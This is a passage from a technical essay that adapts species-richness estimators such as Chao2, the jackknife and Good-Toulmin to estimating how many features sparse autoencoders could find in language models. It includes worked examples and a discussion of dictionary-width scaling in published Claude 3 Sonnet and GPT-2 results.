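$$C = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{found}} \pi_i}{\sum_{i} \pi_i} \approx 1 - \frac{Q_1}{U} = 1 - \frac{3{,}000}{120{,}000} = 97.5\%$$

A more refined formula, which Chao and Colwell also give, uses the doubletons as well and puts the coverage at 97.7%.

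Estimating coverage does not require knowing how rare the missing features are. The 300 new features per run could come from 3,000 missing features that each have a 10% chance of appearing in a run, or from 300,000 that each have a 0.1% chance. Coverage is the same in both cases, but the second has 100 times as many missing features.

### Chao's lower bound

To get from coverage to a number of features, one needs some idea of how hard the missing ones are to find. The statistician Anne Chao used the singletons as a guide. The Good-Turing reasoning also gives their average chance of appearing in a run:

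$$\varphi_1 = \frac{2Q_2}{(T-1)Q_1} = \frac{2{,}000}{27{,}000} \approx 7.4\%$$

If the missing features had the same average chance, it would take $300 / 0.074 = 4{,}050$ of them to supply 300 new features in the next run. Features that escaped all ten runs should be at least as hard to find as those that turned up once. If they are harder to find, there must be more of them. This gives the estimator known as Chao2:

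$$\hat{S}_{Chao2} = S_{obs} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = 20{,}000 + 4{,}050 = 24{,}050$$

By this estimate, the ten runs found about 83% of the features.

The corresponding formula for abundance data, Chao1, leaves out the factor $(T-1)/T$:

$$\hat{S}_{Chao1} = S_{obs} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The estimate would be 24,500 if the same counts came from reading more text with one dictionary and were of latents that fired once and latents that fired twice. Both formulas have variants for surveys without doubletons.

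The catalogue contains 83% of the features but accounts for 97.5% of occurrences, because the missing features are rarer. The average feature found appears in six of the ten runs, whereas missing features have an estimated 7.4% chance of appearing in each run. Each missing feature therefore accounts for about an eighth as many occurrences as a typical one in the catalogue.

Chao2 is a lower bound whatever the individual chances are. Under the incidence model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that

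$$E(Q_0) \ge \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{[E(Q_1)]^2}{2E(Q_2)}$$

where $E$ denotes an expected value. The two sides are equal only if every feature has the same chance. Chao and Colwell point out that, in practice, the estimate is nearly unbiased if the missing features and the singletons have the same average chance, however much the common ones vary.

The true total can be far above the bound. If the network also had 10,000 features that each had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a run, ten runs would find only ten of them on average, nearly all as singletons. Chao2 would rise from 24,050 to about 24,090, while the true total would rise by 10,000.

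Chao and Colwell's formula for a 95% confidence interval gives about 23,670 to 24,470 for the example. This interval reflects only how much the lower bound might vary by chance between sets of ten runs, so the true total could be well outside it. The formula also assumes that features are independent, which latents trained together are not, so the interval can be too narrow or too wide. The lower bound is still valid on average as long as the runs are independent.

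The bound can also hold approximately when the data pool surveys that used different methods. *A Richness Estimator Based on Integrated Data* (2023) derives this version, provided that the samples are large and each rare species has a low chance of detection in every sample. False finds are a greater problem because they add singletons, which can push the estimate above the true total.

### The jackknife and coverage-based estimators

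The jackknife estimates how much a survey has missed by leaving out part of the data. Leaving out one run loses the features found only in that run, which is 300 on average, so nine runs find about 19,700 features. Suppose the number of missing features is proportional to $1/T$. The shortfall after nine runs is then ten-ninths of the shortfall after ten. The difference of 300 is one-ninth of the latter, which must therefore be 2,700. The general formula is

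$$\hat{S}_{J1} = S_{obs} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,Q_1 = 22{,}700$$

The second-order jackknife also considers what happens when two runs are left out:

$$\hat{S}_{J2} = S_{obs} + \frac{2T-3}{T}\,Q_1 - \frac{(T-2)^2}{T(T-1)}\,Q_2 \approx 24{,}390$$

Unlike Chao2, the jackknife is not guaranteed to err on the low side. *A more reliable species richness estimator* tested Chao1 and the first-order jackknife on simulated communities of 1,000 species. When all species were equally common and the sample contained 2,000 individuals, Chao1 averaged 1,000.5 and the jackknife averaged 1,135. When the species were moderately unequal and the sample contained 1,000 individuals, they averaged 858 and 875. Chao1's 95% intervals included the true total in only 20% of those simulations, and the jackknife's never did. A new estimator that also uses the number of species seen three times averaged 922, and its intervals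 included the true total in 84% of simulations.

Another family of estimators begins with coverage. If all features were equally easy to find, coverage would equal the share of features found, and the total would be $20{,}000 / 0.975 \approx 20{,}500$. The incidence-based coverage estimator (ICE) adds a correction for unequal chances. It divides the kinds found into $S_{freq}$ frequent ones, present in more than ten units, and $S_{infr}$ infrequent ones:

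$$\hat{S}_{ICE} = S_{freq} + \frac{S_{infr}}{C} + \frac{Q_1}{C}\,\gamma^2$$

$$\gamma^2 = \max\left\{\frac{S_{infr}}{C}\,\frac{T}{T-1}\,\frac{\sum k(k-1)Q_k}{\left(\sum kQ_k\right)^2} - 1,\ 0\right\}$$

The sums and $C$ cover only the infrequent kinds, and $\gamma^2$ measures how unequal their chances of detection are. Here $T$ is the number of units that contain at least one infrequent kind. The abundance version, ACE, has the same structure but uses counts of individuals instead of units, and its $\gamma^2$ has a slightly different correction for sample size.

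If pairs of runs share 9,000 features on average, $\gamma^2$ is about 0.28 and ICE gives an estimate of roughly 21,400 features. But ICE classes any feature found in ten or fewer runs as infrequent, so with only ten runs it classes all 20,000 that way. Its correction then mostly reflects differences among common features, which are little help in estimating how many features are missing.

### Predicting what more searching would find

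It is often easier to predict how many new kinds a larger survey would find than to estimate how many exist. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya with 118 species he had caught once, 74 he had caught twice, 44 he had caught three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The formula that Good and Toulmin later derived gives

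$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose a survey is expected to catch a species $\lambda$ times. The chance of catching none is $e^{-\lambda}$, and the chance of catching at least one in a further survey $t$ times as large is $1 - e^{-t\lambda}$. Multiplying the two and expanding the second as a series gives

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(t\lambda - \frac{(t\lambda)^2}{2!} + \frac{(t\lambda)^3}{3!} - \dots\right)$$

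Since $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$ is the chance of catching the species exactly $k$ times, adding up over all species gives an estimate of the number of new ones:

$$\hat{U}(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The formula needs no assumption about how common the species are. It works well up to $t = 1$, which doubles the total effort, but breaks down beyond that because the powers of $t$ grow quickly. For four more years in Malaya ($t = 2$), Corbet's counts up to 15 captures give an estimate of 8,388 new species. Leaving out the last term changes the estimate to −188,220.

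Efron and Thisted stabilized the series by shrinking the later terms. They multiplied the $k$-th term by the probability of getting at least $k$ heads in $K$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(1+t)$. The butterfly counts then give about 136 new species in four years with $K = 8$, and about 122 with $K = 7$.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) proved that smoothed estimators of this kind can predict new finds for $t$ up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, $n$, and that no method can reliably go further for every possible population. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) later determined the best achievable error more precisely but did not change this limit. Ignoring constant factors, the natural logarithm is about 16 for a sample of 10 million tokens and about 23 for 10 billion, so reading a thousand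 times as much text raises the limit on $t$ by less than half.

The guarantee is also loose for feature catalogues. Orlitsky and colleagues measure error relative to $tn$, the number of new species if every new individual belonged to a different one. After 10 million tokens, a 1% error at $t = 2$ would be 200,000 latents, more than many dictionaries contain. Orlitsky and colleagues note that the bounds can be tighter for particular populations.

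The dependence between latents need not rule out the method for repeated runs. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) covers samples that are sets of species, where the species in a set can depend on one another. In this setting, the worst-case error of the Good-Toulmin formula is still within a factor of two of the best possible up to $t = 1$.

Chao2 can also predict the results of further runs, if one assumes that the missing features are all equally hard to find. With $\hat{Q}_0 = 4{,}050$ missing features, Chao and Colwell's formula for the number of features found after $t^*$ more runs is

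$$\hat{S}(T + t^*) = S_{obs} + \hat{Q}_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{Q_1}{T\hat{Q}_0 + Q_1}\right)^{t^*}\right]$$

Ten more runs should find about 2,070 new features. It should take 17 more runs to reach 95% of the estimated total, and just over 160 to leave no singletons. The researcher can test the first prediction by training ten more SAEs. If they find many more than 2,070 new features, the estimate of 24,050 is too low.

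### Fitting a curve

A more direct approach is to fit a mathematical function to the discovery curve and extend it. Averaging over the choice of runs to leave out gives 19,700 features for nine runs and about 19,380 for eight. The Michaelis-Menten function levels off at a maximum, $S_{max}$, whereas a power law keeps rising:

$$S(T) = \frac{S_{max}\,T}{B + T} \qquad\qquad S(T) = c\,T^{z}$$

A Michaelis-Menten curve and a power law can both pass exactly through the points for nine and ten runs. For eight runs, the Michaelis-Menten curve gives 19,340 features and the power law gives 19,370, both within 0.3% of the data. The Michaelis-Menten curve levels off at about 23,200 features. The power law, with $z \approx 0.14$, reaches 27,800 after 100 runs and 38,700 after 1,000, and grows without limit.

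More runs might not quickly show whether the number of features levels off. At 20 runs the power law predicts 22,090 features and Chao2 predicts 22,070, although Chao2 levels off at 24,050 and the power law keeps growing. Comparing the fits over the whole curve doesn't help either, because neither fitted function describes the early runs well. One run finds 12,000 features, but the Michaelis-Menten curve gives about 9,000 and the power law about 14,400.

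Gotelli and Colwell advise against estimating richness this way. In their review, functions that fitted the same data equally well often implied very different totals, and curve fitting consistently did worse than the other approaches. The results for the ten runs vary widely:

| Method | Estimated total | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen, two runs sharing 9,000 | 16,000 | Each feature is as easy to find as any other |
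| ICE | 21,400 | Known features show how unequal the chances are |
| Horvitz-Thompson, observed frequencies | 21,800 | A feature's frequency in ten runs is its true chance |
| First-order jackknife | 22,700 | The shortfall is proportional to $1/T$ |
| Michaelis-Menten curve | 23,200 | The discovery curve has this shape |
| Chao2 | 24,050 or more | Missing features are no easier to find than singletons |
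| Second-order jackknife | 24,390 | The shortfall follows a slightly more flexible formula in $T$ |
| Power law | No limit | The discovery curve never levels off |

### Different totals behind the same data

More data would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not necessarily reveal the total. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that populations of very different sizes can produce essentially identical observations when some individuals are easier to catch than others. Statisticians say the population size is not identifiable in such cases.

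A follow-up by Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives worked examples. In one, researchers set traps on five occasions in two animal populations. The chances of capture follow a logit-normal distribution in one population and a beta distribution in the other. For every 100 animals caught at least once, the expected results are:

| Population | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught |
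|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

Only an enormous sample could distinguish the two sets of captures, yet the second population has almost twice as many uncaught animals for every 100 caught. Chao2 gives about 25 uncaught animals for either row, which is a valid lower bound for both populations but far below the true number in each.

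In another of Link's examples, two populations produce exactly the same expected captures over six occasions, but one has 15 uncaught animals per 100 caught and the other has 22. No one could tell them apart from six occasions, however many animals there were. Every animal in both populations has at least a 5% chance of being caught during the survey, so the problem doesn't depend on animals that are almost impossible to catch.

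*On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gave a general criterion for when the data determine the population size within a chosen family of distributions. If researchers knew that the animals' chances of being caught followed a beta distribution, for example, they could estimate the total. But Link's examples show that the data may not be enough to tell which family is right. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) argued that the model is identifiable if one uses the full likelihood, including the probability of the number of animals caught. Even so, the paper's estimates of the uncaught fraction converge to the sharpest lower bound that the data allow, which may be less than the true fraction.

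Abundance data have similar limits. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) proves that any valid confidence interval for the number of species must be one-sided unless one restricts the possible populations. A method that guarantees an upper limit at the stated confidence level must often give infinity as that limit. The paper quotes Good's view that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound", since there may be a very large number of extremely rare species.

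Mao and Lindsay also derived a series of increasing lower bounds that starts with Chao1. In one of their datasets, 2,586 fragments of genetic sequence came from 1,825 different genes, with 1,434 genes seen once and 253 seen twice. Chao1 gives a total of about 5,900 genes, and the next bound gives about 7,400. The higher bounds use more of the counts and are closer to the true total on average, but are more sensitive to chance. A cautious 95% lower limit on the total is about 4,400. On the same data, a coverage-based estimator gives about 10,000 and another published formula gives a negative number.

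An upper bound requires an assumption about the rarest features. In the ten-run example, another run would find about 300 new features. If every feature had at least a 1% chance of appearing in a run, there could be at most $300 / 0.01 = 30{,}000$ missing features and 50,000 in all. With a minimum chance of 0.1%, the upper bound on the total would be 320,000. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statistical methods for estimating a total generally require such a minimum as an input. Researchers cannot estimate this minimum from the survey, because features below it would barely show up in the data.

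Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds a stated threshold. This number is much easier to estimate, and in their simulations the estimates of it were often closer to the full total than direct estimates of that total were. For features, one might estimate how many have at least a 5% chance of appearing in a run and make no claim about the rest.

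### How the estimators have performed

Ecologists have tested these methods by taking small samples from thoroughly surveyed sites. In the soil survey of tree seedlings, Chao2 levelled off after about 30 of the 121 samples, and the estimate from the full set suggested that the survey had missed only one or two species beyond the 34 it found. But Gotelli and Colwell report that most estimators underestimate the number of species on most datasets, and that their estimates often keep rising as the sample grows. They still prefer the Chao and jackknife estimators to the alternatives.

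The best-known application outside ecology is Efron and Thisted's 1976 estimate of Shakespeare's vocabulary. They treated each word in his known works as an individual and each distinct word form as a species. The works contain 884,647 words and 31,534 distinct forms, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Efron and Thisted estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more forms. Coverage is about 98.4%, so a new work would contain few words that aren't in the known ones, even though by this estimate the known works include less than half of his vocabulary.

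In 1985, a scholar attributed a newly found poem of 429 words to Shakespeare, which gave Thisted and Efron a chance to test the method. They calculated that a genuine poem of that length should contain about seven words absent from his other works, and this one contained nine. The match is good, but scholars still dispute who wrote the poem. Even if Shakespeare did, it is too short to test the estimate of 35,000 further words, since it is only about 0.05% as long as his known works.

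Marcel Böhme applied the same methods to software testing in 2018. Fuzzers are programs that search for bugs by running other software on many generated inputs. Böhme treated each input as an individual and each part of the program it reached as a species, so that he could estimate from the number of singletons how likely the next input was to reach something new. In 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported that the standard estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk for fuzzers that build new inputs from earlier successes, because the chance of reaching a given bug rises during the search. The estimators assume that this chance stays constant. Researchers who adjust their SAEs after each run to find features that earlier runs missed would violate the same assumption.

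The closest application to feature catalogues is KnowSum, a method for estimating how much language models know, which Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked nine models for lists of mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, in 30,000 separate queries. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used the smoothed formula to estimate how many more theorems each model would name if they collected 100 times as many further answers. They did the same for human diseases.

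The estimates changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was one, two or three times the size of the part they used. Estimating what a hundredfold extension would find is much more ambitious, because 100 is far larger than the logarithm of the number of answers requested from each model (600,000), which is about 13.

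Some of the estimates also contradict each other. For DeepSeek-V3, the method estimates 241 known theorems, but only 203 when the count also includes lemmas, conjectures, formulas and other named results. For Qwen2.5-7B, it estimates that 95 diseases of particular body parts had yet to appear, but that no diseases remained unseen when all kinds were counted. At least one estimate in each pair must be wrong, because the broader category includes everything in the narrower one.

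Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates stopped rising much beyond about 80. But the formula levels off in this way with any data. If it uses the first eight counts, then as $t$ grows the estimate approaches

$$8f_1 - 28f_2 + 56f_3 - \dots - f_8$$

These weights no longer depend on $t$. With only the first two counts, the limit is $2f_1 - f_2$, the second-order jackknife for abundance data. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that a model has few theorems left to name.

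## Discovery curves against dictionary width

Researchers often train dictionaries of several widths on the same layer, so the easiest discovery curve to draw is the number of features found against the number of latents. If that curve levelled off, the height of the plateau would be a natural estimate of the total number of features. Researchers have looked for such a plateau since 2022.

### Early attempts

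The first attempt was an interim report from 2022, which Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recap in *Minor sparse coding update*, slides from early 2023. They built artificial activations from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five directions active at a time, and trained SAEs on these activations. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered nearly all the directions when their dictionaries had one to eight times as many latents as there were directions.

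The true feature directions in a real network are unknown, so the team looked for signs that a dictionary was wide enough. One was the appearance of dead latents. If there are fewer latents than features, every latent has a feature to represent, but if there are more, the surplus latents should die. Another sign was agreement between dictionaries of different widths, since two incorrect dictionaries would probably differ. The third was a range of penalties over which the loss barely changed, but this proved hard to use, and the team dropped it in 2023.

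On a layer of a small language model, also with 256 dimensions, the signs did not point to a single number of features. No latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400, which would mean at least 400 features per dimension. The loss was flattest at about 32,000 latents. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, so it didn't clearly indicate any width. The team warned readers not to rely on the figure of 100,000.

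Agreement between dictionaries is a doubtful sign that they have found every feature. On the artificial data, agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary with half as many latents as there were features. A narrow dictionary that learns the most common features will agree with wider ones even while it is missing many others.

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a small 2023 study, compared two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and reported more than 600 features based on close matches between them. It also gave a guess, without a derivation, that 8,000 to 16,000 features were learnable. Most of the poorly matched latents it examined hardly ever fired. After training on more data, the study found more latents that seemed meaningful but were poorly matched, so each dictionary had probably missed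 features that the other found.

The other study, *Reading The Dictionary* by Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, did find a plateau. It trained dictionaries of 512 to about 16,000 latents on a one-layer transformer. The number of live latents stayed roughly constant, so nearly all the extra latents were dead. A few hundred latents may have captured all the network's features, but the study counted any latent that fired on fewer than one token in a million as dead, which would exclude the rarest features. Extra latents can also die because the penalty is too strong or the training too short.

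Later work also casts doubt on the original success on artificial data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. None recovered all the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a learned direction and the closest true one was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, but they show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the correct features.

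### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The largest published set of widths for a production model is still the one from May 2024 for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave approximate shares of dead latents, from which the live counts follow:

| Width | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

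From the first dictionary to the second, width grew by a factor of 4 and the live count by a factor of 2.65. From the second to the third, the factors were 8 and 4.31. Both steps fit a power law with nearly the same exponent:

$$\frac{\ln 2.65}{\ln 4} \approx 0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 4.31}{\ln 8} \approx 0.70$$

Doubling the width increased the number of live latents by about 62%, with no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued, a dictionary would need about 19 billion latents to have a billion live ones.

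Three points can't show that the trend does continue. Let $w$ be the width and $A$ the number of live latents, both in millions, and consider the curve

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{200} + 1.002\,w^{-0.7155}$$

This curve levels off at 200 million live latents, yet it gives shares of dead latents of 2.0%, 34.5% and 65.4%, which round to the published figures.

The three dictionaries may also have had different amounts of training. For the widest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps that they estimated would give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. In their analysis, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so a larger budget meant less text per latent. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Some of the widest dictionary's 22 million dead latents may therefore result from its training rather than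 a shortage of features.

A dictionary can reach a low loss before it has trained long enough to be used in a discovery curve. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that 5 million tokens were enough to reproduce much of the behaviour of an SAE trained on 500 million, but that separately trained dictionaries needed more data before they reliably learned the same features. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000.

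The test for dead latents could also flatten the curve at larger widths. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 57% chance of firing at least once in the 10 million tokens the team checked, and one that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 10% chance. If a much wider dictionary learned features that rare, the test would count most of them as dead, and the curve would level off even though the dictionary was still learning new features.

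### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts had their own latents. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. To look for a concept's latent, they gave Claude a prompt that mentioned the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was central to any of the explanations.

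Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was similar across the four categories. It was therefore roughly one token in a million for the narrowest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the widest. Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents put the results from all three dictionaries on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

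By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That may be why the widest dictionary lacked features for many London boroughs that Sonnet could name.

The rule comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and it may not hold for features such as deception, whose frequency can't be measured by counting a single word. It also doesn't explain why a rare concept has no latent. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a concept too rare for the SAEs to learn may also have been too rare for Sonnet to form a feature.

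### What Zipf's law implies for the curve

Suppose that a network has features for $N$ concepts and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common one occurs on a share $c/i$ of tokens. Treat the threshold as sharp, so that a dictionary with $A$ live latents contains every concept with a frequency of at least $1/A$. Then it contains the concepts for which

$$\frac{c}{i} \ge \frac{1}{A}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad i \le cA$$

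The number of concepts found is therefore

$$D(A) = \min(cA,\ N)$$

The curve is a straight line until the dictionary reaches the rarest concept, where the curve abruptly becomes flat. Its slope before that point depends on $c$, and $N$ has no effect on the curve until then.

If the most common concept occurs on almost every token, $c$ is about 1. The three Sonnet dictionaries would then contain about 1.03, 2.73 and 11.7 million concepts whether the network has 15 million features or 15 billion, so no method of fitting or extending the curve could distinguish the two networks.

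When concept frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law, the curve bends, but the bend is no more informative about the total number of concepts. If the $i$-th concept has frequency $c/i^s$, the dictionary contains $(cA)^{1/s}$ concepts. With $s = 1.5$, doubling the number of live latents adds only 59% more concepts. This slowdown depends on how quickly concepts become rarer and is the same however many remain.

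A dictionary with a sharp threshold contains no concepts rarer than that threshold, so it has no chance finds of rare concepts like the singletons in a species survey. The real threshold is gradual, so some concepts just below it do get a latent. These might help predict what a slightly wider dictionary would find, but they reveal little about concepts a thousand times rarer.

The two networks' dictionaries would differ in reconstruction error. With $c = 1$, an average token in the larger network would have about seven more active features ($\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$), all of them missing from the dictionaries. But missing features are only one of several causes of reconstruction error.

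### When one feature takes many latents

So far each concept has used only one latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what happens when some features can use more. They treat training as a way of dividing $w$ latents among the features so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it.

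If a feature is either on or off, one latent represents it and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the $w$ most common features, so the number of features found equals the width. But additional latents can keep improving the approximation of a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays. Adding a latent to a common curved feature may therefore lower the loss more than using that latent for a rare feature not yet represented.

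Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found stays proportional to the width. If it is smaller, then

$$D(w) \propto w^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the number of features found per latent falls towards zero. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common feature was curved, but it absorbed so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found just 3 million features.

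Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their experiments on artificial data, the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05 and could absorb at least 10,000 latents. When the strength of the feature also varied, as it seems to in real networks, the SAE used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. They also found few near-duplicate directions in Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, though such duplicates should appear if many latents crowd onto one curve. However, Bhalla and colleagues found latents along curved features in Llama 3.1 8B, which is evidence that real dictionaries do behave this way.

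The evidence on $\alpha$ is also unclear. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fired, and found that frequency fell with rank $i$ roughly as $i^{-0.74}$ in one and $i^{-0.57}$ in the other. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes imply a negative $\alpha$, in which case curved features would not slow discovery. Splitting and absorption may also make the frequencies of latents differ from those of features.

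With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives an exponent of 0.70, the same as for Sonnet's live latents. This is probably a coincidence, since the formula counts features and every latent in the model is alive. Still, it means a smooth power law could arise because dictionaries use many latents for a few features, as well as because there are many rare features.

The benefit of extra width also varies between layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries to measure how quickly reconstruction error falls with width in all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The dimension and curvature of the set of activations at each layer predicted this rate better than the layer's depth did. A curve from Sonnet's middle layer may therefore be a poor guide to its other layers, although most layers in the study had dictionaries of only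 two widths, and the study measured reconstruction error rather than the number of features.

### Separating new latents from refinements

A discovery curve would be more useful if it counted only latents that add new information. Leask and colleagues developed a method for this called SAE stitching, which copies a latent from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. If the reconstruction error falls, the narrow dictionary was missing information. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary probably already covered that information and now adds it twice.

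For example, the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary are for words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and their cosine similarity to it is at most about 0.35. The narrow dictionary's average error is 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" latent fires than on other text, while the wide dictionary's is 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.99.

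Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues class a latent as new if its cosine with every latent in the narrow dictionary is below 0.7. An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, shows how well this rule predicts the effect of adding each of the 1,536 latents on its own:

| Class | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
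|---|---|---|
| New (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Refinement or repeat (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

The rule predicted the effect correctly for 80% of the latents. Most of its mistakes involved latents it classed as refinements or repeats, which still lowered the error. Adding all 657 new latents to the narrow dictionary at once reduced its error by almost 10%.

Bussmann and Leask then built a pool of distinct latents. They started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the wider ones in order, adding each latent whose cosine with everything already in the pool was below 0.7. They report the size of the pool at three stages, from which one can calculate the share of latents that were new:

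| Widest dictionary included | Latents examined since the previous stage | Added to the pool | Share added | Size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% | 1,425 |
| 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% | 10,485 |
| 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% | 40,214 |

This discovery curve hardly bends, even though it excludes close duplicates. Between the stages in the table, the pool grew as width to the power of about 0.96 and then 0.97. Retraining alone can't explain most of the additions, because 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width. All the dictionaries were trained on the same 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty, which makes them easier to compare than Sonnet's. However, the wider ones had less text per latent.

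The pool probably overstates the number of features, because it keeps an old latent even when a wider dictionary has replaced it with several specific ones. It counts the old latent and all the specific ones if they differ enough from one another. The pool of 10,485 had about 110 latents active at a time, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288, which suggests that many pooled latents overlap. As the pool grew, overlapping latents increasingly added the same directions more than once, and Bussmann and Leask had to retrain the writing directions to correct this.

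### Why width is a poor measure of effort

Doubling the width of a dictionary normally means training a new one from scratch, and the new dictionary may lack some of the old latents, as happened when Sonnet's San Francisco latent split. This differs from doubling the length of an ecological survey, which keeps everything from the first half.

The turnover is smaller than this example might suggest. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries of Peng and colleagues persisted, and more common features were more likely to persist. Wider dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer list of narrow ones. With an ordinary clustering method on the same data, all the clusters became smaller as their number grew.

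Some of the latents that disappear may not have been features. In one of the 4,096-latent dictionaries, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, while the 131,072-latent dictionary had more specific latents for these subjects. A discovery curve that kept the mixed latent and added the specific ones would overcount the features by one.

Even if wider dictionaries kept every earlier find, they would still not be repeated samples. Chao2 assumes that a given feature has the same chance of appearing in every sampling unit. Suppose instead that a dictionary of width $w$ always contains exactly the $w$ most common features, and that a researcher treats the eight GPT-2 widths from 768 to 98,304 as eight sampling units. The singletons are the 49,152 features that appear only in the widest dictionary, and the doubletons are the 24,576 that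 appear only in the two widest. Chao2 then gives

$$98{,}304 + \frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{49{,}152^2}{2 \times 24{,}576} = 141{,}312$$

The result is the same whether the network has 100,000 features or 100 billion. If it has 100,000, the result is above the true total, so it isn't even a lower bound. The version of the bound for surveys that mix different methods doesn't help either, because it only works if each rare feature has a low chance of appearing in each sample, and here that chance is either zero or one.

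The estimate depends on which widths the researcher chose. Keeping only every other dictionary, those with 1,536, 6,144, 24,576 and 98,304 latents, gives 73,728 singletons and 18,432 doubletons. The estimate rises to 208,896, although the remaining dictionaries together contain the same features as the full set. Training several dictionaries at one width from different random starting points avoids this problem because a given feature then has the same chance of appearing in every run.

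## Discovery curves against repeated training runs and against text

Several research groups have trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If training finds a particular feature for 30% of seeds, that feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any run. Chao2 assumes that each feature's chance of appearing is constant across runs, as it is here.

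### The table of finds

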